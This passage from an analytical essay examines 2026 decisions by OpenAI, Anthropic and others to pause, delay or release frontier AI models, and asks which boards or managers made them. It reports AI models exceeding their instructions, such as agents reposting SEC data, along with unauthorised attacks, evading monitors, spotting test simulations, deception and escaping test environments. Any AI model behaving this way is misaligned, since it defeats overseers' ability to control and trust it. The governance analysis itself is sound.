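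Commenters quoted in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) suggested that the pause might be marketing, or a respectable excuse for a training run that was going badly. They noted that nobody outside the company could check whether the security work was finished. The timing counts somewhat against the marketing theory, because a delay would have been expensive when OpenAI's operating loss had just grown from $9.3 billion in one quarter to $12.3 billion in the next, and investors were already disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic. The timing doesn't count against the other theory, because a company would have even more reason to hide a failed training run from unhappy investors.

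OpenAI made one change that may matter more than the two weeks. An automated system now monitors training and testing that involve tools, and alerts staff if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when responders had to find a reason to stop. The monitoring is expensive, using about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The rule stops one activity at a time, and OpenAI can change it whenever it likes.

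### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI initially limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

The test results gave reasons both to release the model and to wait. Most of these comparisons are with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model:

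| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking | Astra refused 91.5%, Sol 59% |
| Very hard tasks with a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems | Astra never tried, Sol tried in 56% of tests |
| More than 54,000 simulated work tasks | Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour |
| Whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning | Astra is harder to monitor and can sometimes evade monitors when told to |
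| Simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute, published 28 September | Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models |

The first four results are OpenAI's. The company also disclosed the weakness in monitoring, in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, and deserves credit for doing so. But the good results depend partly on observing the model's behaviour, so they are less reassuring when the model is harder to monitor. The British result, which Jackson reported, conflicts more directly with OpenAI's results. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so neither set of tests establishes how it behaves when it treats the stakes as real.

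OpenAI has not explained who gave the final approval. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, staff advise, the company's leaders decide and the SSC oversees them. Kolter's testimony about a "final review" implies that the committee would normally have examined a model like this one, and it evidently did not block the release. But neither of the September announcements mentions the committee, so they don't show whether it questioned the company closely or just accepted a summary.

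### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching American government websites. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Hours later the company paused training of its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again (The Korea Herald, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, 2026).

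The federal government does not seem to have forced this. President Trump told reporters around the same time that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But lawmakers, experts, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown.

On the following Monday OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Associated Press reported that it was more persistent than its predecessors in finishing a task, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson reported that it had also scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a company would normally want to present a new product.

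This halt was more impressive than the training pauses in one respect. OpenAI had a model it could have sold, but withheld it because of how it behaved in tests, before any known accident involving it. Management listened to the researchers who raised concerns, whereas TEPCO's management did not listen to its engineers. This is some evidence that the knowledge condition can hold inside an AI developer.

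Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI apparently made it without any outside authority. An employee announced it, which suggests that management made it, but the SSC may have asked for the delay beforehand. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision and wanted a way to find out how the company had reached it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the model was very dangerous or only slightly disappointing.

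Training resumed four weeks after the second pause began. On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The only condition OpenAI had published for resuming was its own confidence, whereas the Federal Reserve set conditions in advance when it capped Wells Fargo and required an outside review before lifting the cap.

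### Who made each decision

Public statements identify a decision-maker in few of the 2026 cases:

| Date | Decision | Who appears to have made it | Known part of the SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Stop some research and lock away the prototype | Management | Oversaw the review and received briefings |
| July to August | Pause some training for two weeks; hold back the largest run until 28 August | Management, by Altman's account | None disclosed |
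| 7 August | Pause Astra work that lacked the new security | Probably management | None disclosed |
| 3 September | Release GPT-6 Astra | Probably management | None disclosed, though it normally reviews models |
| 25 September | Pause training of the latest models | Unclear, probably management | None disclosed |
| 28 September | Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably management | None disclosed |
| 23 October | Resume training | Unclear, probably management | None disclosed |

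OpenAI has not announced that the full board of either the company or the Foundation voted on any of these. The only halts publicly credited to directors are the ones Kolter described in May, before these events.

Managers may still have acted partly because of the committee. They know that the SSC can delay a release, and may prefer to withdraw a weak model before the review. Jain's team could have held back GPT-6.1 Astra for that reason, but the record would look the same either way. The committee's minutes might settle the question, but OpenAI keeps them confidential.

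None of these decisions changed the core strategy. Each pause was meant to make it safe to keep building more capable models, and OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. In August, Altman still expected to release a new model soon.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the now standard method of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything concerning OpenAI.

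Christiano is an uncomfortable choice for OpenAI. He has warned that AI could soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. Nemeth's experiments suggest that a sincere dissenter like him is more useful than a director who plays devil's advocate. He also understands the test results well enough to notice what a presentation omits, which few company directors could do.

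Before Christiano joined the SSC, Kolter needed the votes of two of the other three members for a majority, and all three were directors of the company. Christiano may attend the company's board meetings but has no vote there, so he, like Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. If the other members have all stayed, the committee now has five members, and Kolter and Christiano need one more vote for a majority.

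They are much further from a majority on the Foundation's full board. It had ten directors in early September and Christiano became the eleventh, so the two of them would need four more votes to replace the company's directors. Not For Private Gain counts six of the earlier ten as having business ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, lead banks that are OpenAI customers. Customers may well want OpenAI's models to be safe, but they are unlikely to want OpenAI to stop supplying them.

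The second pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra both came within three weeks of Christiano's appointment, but there is no public evidence that he had a part in either.

### A committee without visible staff

In September, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff to help the SSC, whose members are part-time directors with other jobs. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and it had no chief executive. When a lawyer at the *Musk v. Altman* trial asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The critics found this worrying because he chairs both boards.

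The SSC may have help that outsiders can't see. OpenAI agreed in the restructuring to provide the nonprofit with the people and resources it reasonably needs, but the contract is not public. Company employees can prepare reports for the committee, and outside experts worked on the July review. But the employees also work for the managers the committee is supposed to check, and Adams and Ferreira's model predicts that bad news will be withheld in that situation.

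Cost can't be the obstacle. The Foundation's share of OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion. Twenty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost

$20 million / $200 billion = 0.01%

of that. They could read raw test results, talk to engineers and attend to warnings like the ones in June, which a part-time director would probably never see.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told O'Brien in November 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic about Kolter's committee if it could "hire staff and play a robust role". Ten months later, he and four others signed the critical report. The five are campaigners, and they also acknowledged good signs, including the delays Kolter described. But OpenAI could answer their complaint about staff with a list of names.

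### The report OpenAI owes the public

OpenAI must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. It had not published the first by early September, and the anniversary of the restructuring is in late October. Not For Private Gain wants the report to describe how the SSC has used its power and what it knew before the July break-in.

The critics also ask about OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Under the Charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. Unlike the rules on delays and releases, the Charter's promise is a written commitment to give up OpenAI's core strategy.

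The promise would be hard to enforce. Somebody at OpenAI would have to decide that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy, and hardly anyone there would gain from deciding so. The directors who talked to Anthropic in November 2023 were considering something similar, and three days later most of them had lost their seats. The promise is still on OpenAI's website, but the company has given little indication of how it would carry it out.

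## The record of Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX

Anthropic also slowed down in 2026. It limited the release of Claude Mythos, postponed training its next model and restricted its own staff's use of a new model. Management seems to have made these decisions, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust may have influenced the Mythos release. Much less is public about Google, Meta and SpaceX.

### How the Trust has used its votes

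Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023. The trustees chose their first director eight months later and their fourth in April 2026.

| Appointed | Director | Background |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps (resigned May 2026) | Co-founder of the data company Confluent |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and White House official |
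| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis |

All four know how to run a large organisation, but none built their reputation in AI research. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic, so he at least comes from an industry where outside experts can stop a project. When Narasimhan joined, the Trust's chair, Neil Shah, described the Trust's role as choosing directors who will balance the company's commitments to stockholders and to its mission, but did not mention stopping any of the company's work.

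The trustees have not been quick to fill board seats. Press reports in 2024 expected the Trust to be able to choose a majority of the board by that November, but it did not have a majority until April 2026, and lost it about a month later when Kreps resigned. By comparison, the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of Novo Nordisk's board in 24 days. Good candidates may be hard to find, since they need to understand AI and have no awkward business ties. But Anthropic went five months without a full board. In that time it prepared to sell shares to the public and disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

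The trustees change often. The first five were Shah, Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Zachary Robinson and Paul Christiano. Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, left within months. Christiano, the Trust's best-known AI researcher, left in April 2024 for a government job and now sits on the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, would join the trust. He was no longer a trustee by October. Ben Bernanke joined in July (Anthropic, 2026) and Christopher Stubbs in October, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). At least nine people have now served, and Shah is the only original trustee left.

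Two of the four trustees in late October had served for under four months. Having no past decisions to defend might have made them more willing to object, but they would have needed to learn quickly, and mostly from Anthropic, how the company tests its models.

### The Mythos release and the scaling policy

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations that could use it for defence. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei later said the company had held Mythos back for four months. The Financial Times has reported that Anthropic's trustees hear about launches in advance and encouraged the company to limit this one.

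That would be the clearest known case of the Trust affecting a release, but it is still far from a forced halt. The trustees gave advice, and Anthropic's managers had their own good reasons to be careful with a model that could help criminals break into banks. Outsiders don't know whether the managers would have released it more widely without that advice. In June Anthropic sold a version with more safeguards to the general public, so the restriction delayed a product but didn't change the company's strategy.

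Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy also required the board to consult the Trust before approving changes to the policy. Under the October 2024 version, if the chief executive decided to proceed with a model after a safety assessment, he had to share that decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead. The trustees were therefore entitled to be informed and to comment, but they could not veto the decision.

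The trustees' advice on version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the general promise to pause, is not publicly known. Anthropic adopted that version in February 2026, two months before the Trust's directors became a majority, and has kept revising the policy since. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to how the company reviews its risk reports. The Trust's part in those changes is also unclear, although the trustees could have told the public if they had objected.

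### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company was slowing down. News reports differed on what it had paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported a six-week delay to the release of the latest model, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported a delay in training.

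Amodei's essay describes several separate steps, and the six weeks apply only to training, as Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, explains:

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research |
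| General release of new frontier models | Until the classifiers that detect misuse improve | Sales of existing models |
| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | While staff test it and strengthen monitoring | Limited use |
| Use of each new frontier model in research on making models more capable | 14 days after training, as an experiment | Research with older models |

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently" paused general releases but did not give a date. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it is hard to tell which launches the pause delayed.

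He said Anthropic delayed the training to improve the security of its model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model, and to improve the model's alignment. No particular incident prompted the decision, he said. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). These moves make the delay more believable, because a company that only wanted publicity could have announced the six-week delay without reassigning anyone.

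Amodei presented all this as the company's decision. The reports by ABC News, Nolan, Johnson and Rojas mention neither a board vote nor any advice from the Trust. The directors may well have discussed it, since boards normally hear about delays to the company's most important project. On the public evidence, though, the halt was voluntary.

The delay was also more than Anthropic had led investors to expect. In October Mowshowitz took the share filing to mean that the company would not slow its frontier models on its own, but about a month later it did, slightly. No published rule required the delay or prevents Amodei from ending it. He said the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but he gave no measure of satisfactory progress. OpenAI resumed training in October on much the same basis.

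### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called six weeks "substantial", ABC News reported, because the leading American developers usually trail one another by a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, is less impressed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the training delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Taking the middle of that range,

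2.5 / 42 ≈ 6%

of the six weeks would remain as a real delay in what worries people most.

The number is so low because research continues in the meantime. If Anthropic's researchers find a better training method in December, the run that starts in January can use it, and the resulting model may be nearly as good as it would have been without the delay. Amodei expects the smaller-scale research to make up some of the delay, "but far from all". He was talking about one model's schedule, and Lifland about when AI in general becomes dangerous, so both statements can be roughly right.

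Lifland thinks the 14-day wait matters more. AI developers increasingly use each model to help build the next one. If every new model has to wait two weeks before it can help, the lost time adds up over many generations. He estimates the following delays if Anthropic kept the rule throughout a period of very rapid progress, and compares them with the longer wait that Amodei wants in law:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
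|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges, from a model of something that has never happened, and a reader could reasonably halve or double all of them. He also wants AI research to pause altogether while governments negotiate. The comparison between the two measures is more reliable than the figures themselves, because it depends mainly on whether research continues during the wait.

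Either way, the delay doesn't change the core strategy. Amodei wrote that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. That is a promise to abandon the core strategy, but as with the promise in OpenAI's Charter, the company itself decides whether the condition has been met. The people making that decision have spent years building a company on the belief that AI can be built safely.

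### What the share price can show

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. The company has about 17 billion shares, so a rise of $14.57 each added roughly

17 billion × $14.57 ≈ $250 billion

to its value. It is tempting to conclude that investors don't mind safety delays, or even like them. If that were true, it would remove one of the main reasons for directors to be timid.

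One day's price can't establish this, though it does show that mentioning a delay doesn't always trigger a sell-off. The price also reflects everything else investors learned that day. Nolan reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which would suggest very powerful unreleased models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI's leaders also published an essay that Monday in favour of limits on AI. If investors expected rivals to slow down too, they would expect Anthropic to lose less from its delay.

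Economists usually handle this problem by comparing a share's movement with its normal daily swings and with the rest of the market. Monday was only Anthropic's seventh day of trading, so nobody knew the normal swing for its shares. A jump of 15.9% is extraordinary for a share that typically moves by 2% a day, but not for one that moves by 10%, as a newly listed share might.

The delay was also easy to tolerate because customers could still buy every existing model. An investor may gladly wait six weeks for a safer product but strongly oppose a two-year halt. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests a better test, which is whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. Anthropic did not face that test in its first weeks as a listed company.

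### What METR's reviewers found

A board needs reliable information before it can stop anything, and Anthropic has begun to let outsiders check some of what its managers say. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined that section of the August report. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low.

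They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

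If limited capabilities are the main protection, that protection weakens as models improve. ABC News reported that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The review covers models as of July, so a director deciding on January's training run can't take reassurance from it.

The October review was also based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions, which counts in the company's favour. Still, a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish is in a weaker position than a drug trial's monitoring committee, which sees the raw results before the company does.

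METR had much better access for its second review. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and much other internal data, and let the researchers interview staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic disagreed, though its own policy treats that threshold as important.

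Johnson reports that Anthropic has since placed evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture inside the company with "employee-like access". The evaluators could give the board and the Trust a source of bad news that doesn't depend on managers, which Boeing's directors never had. But they can't order a halt, and Anthropic could later end the arrangement unless a law requires it. It would help if the evaluators reported directly to the trustees, who have the votes but little technical knowledge.

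### Doubts among the staff

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. In tests, the companies had found these models hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

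OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. Anthropic's announcement six days later is consistent with that reply, although the decision to postpone training must have come earlier, because the run was due to start in November.

Anthropic's reply is also correct about internal models, since the break-in at Hugging Face involved a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

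Two dozen sources are a small fraction of the thousands of people who work at the two companies, and worried employees have more reason than others to call a journalist. Not everyone shares their worries. Lotz cites another Axios report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems, a view Amodei has rejected. An accurate survey of staff opinion would be very useful, but neither company has published one.

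Staff opinion matters because employees have power at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's staff reversed the board's decision in 2023, and Anthropic's could vote on the director who has the deciding vote between the Trust and the founders. If most employees came to think that training should stop, a halt would be far easier to order and maintain. But the most worried employees may leave before any such vote. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. Jacob Coxon, a former employee who resigned over safety, spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Employees who stay own shares in a company that has just become much more valuable.

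### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei doesn't want to leave all this to companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before new models help to build their successors, and limits on the pace of frontier development.

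Lifland quotes Amodei as saying that the government should be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, through a defined process that avoids secret or arbitrary decisions. That would close the largest gap in existing powers. It would also make some of Anthropic's halts compulsory rather than voluntary, because an official could order a delay without Amodei's agreement.

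For the last part, Amodei considers two methods. The government could cap the computing power that developers spend on AI research, or block models that pass certain capability levels until their safeguards catch up. He prefers the second because it rewards developers for making their models safer. Lifland prefers the cap. An inspector can measure computing power, but someone has to judge whether safeguards are good enough, and METR's reviews show how uncertain such judgments are even with good access. But a cap makes a careful developer wait as long as a careless one.

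In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that companies should stay liable for harm and that states should be free to pass stricter laws, but he disputes that good management and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Anthropic's "race to the top" is meant to make competitors copy its safety practices. He thinks those practices are still badly inadequate and that the company also draws competitors into a race to build superintelligence.

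In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objected to the proposal's source, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares. A leader has an obvious interest in rules that make it harder for rivals to catch up. But a power to block internal training would also restrict the leader, perhaps more than anyone, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the proposal. Karpf's main point still holds, because even a sincere chief executive is a poor choice to decide how fast everyone should go.

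### What is known about Google, Meta and SpaceX

Karpf notes that Elon Musk and Sam Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Musk had also signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months, and he founded xAI the same month. His support for a general slowdown may be sincere, but so far he has not been the first to slow down.

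No well-known case shows the board of Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX stopping the development of more capable AI, or even publicly questioning it. The known halts at these companies came from managers, staff or regulators:

| Company | What stopped | Who caused it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Work on Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon | Management, after thousands of staff protested | Google let the contract expire, and later returned to military work |
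| Google, 2023 | The European launch of the chatbot Bard | Management, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns | Bard launched there about a month later |
| Google, 2024 | Images of people made by Gemini | Management, after users found historical errors | The feature returned within months |
| Meta, 2024 | Training AI on Europeans' public posts | Management, at the Irish regulator's request | Training began in 2025 |
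| X, 2024 | Training xAI's Grok on some Europeans' posts | The Irish regulator, which went to court | X agreed to a lasting restriction on that data |

The Irish regulator's record is fairly good for a small agency, but it was enforcing privacy law. It could object to a company training a model on people's personal photos, but it could not limit how capable the model became. None of the five halts concerned a loss of control, and the companies kept building larger models throughout.

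Johnson reports that models from Google and Meta also got out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. In the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of paused work. If the directors of Alphabet or Meta asked for something similar, they have not made it widely known.

Their silence is weak evidence that they did nothing. The public learned that OpenAI's safety committee had formally delayed two models only because its chair had to testify in court. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that Alphabet's board has intervened over AI safety, and that one such intervention in ten becomes public. After hearing nothing, the outsider should lower the estimate only to

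(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

A systematic search of company filings and court records might turn up cases that the press missed. It would be more informative for Alphabet than for Meta or SpaceX, where Zuckerberg and Musk each own enough voting stock to replace directors who halted their AI work. Replacing Alphabet's directors would require persuading both founders, who gave up running the company in 2019. Alphabet's directors might therefore have more room to object, but if they have done so, the evidence is probably in unpublished board minutes.
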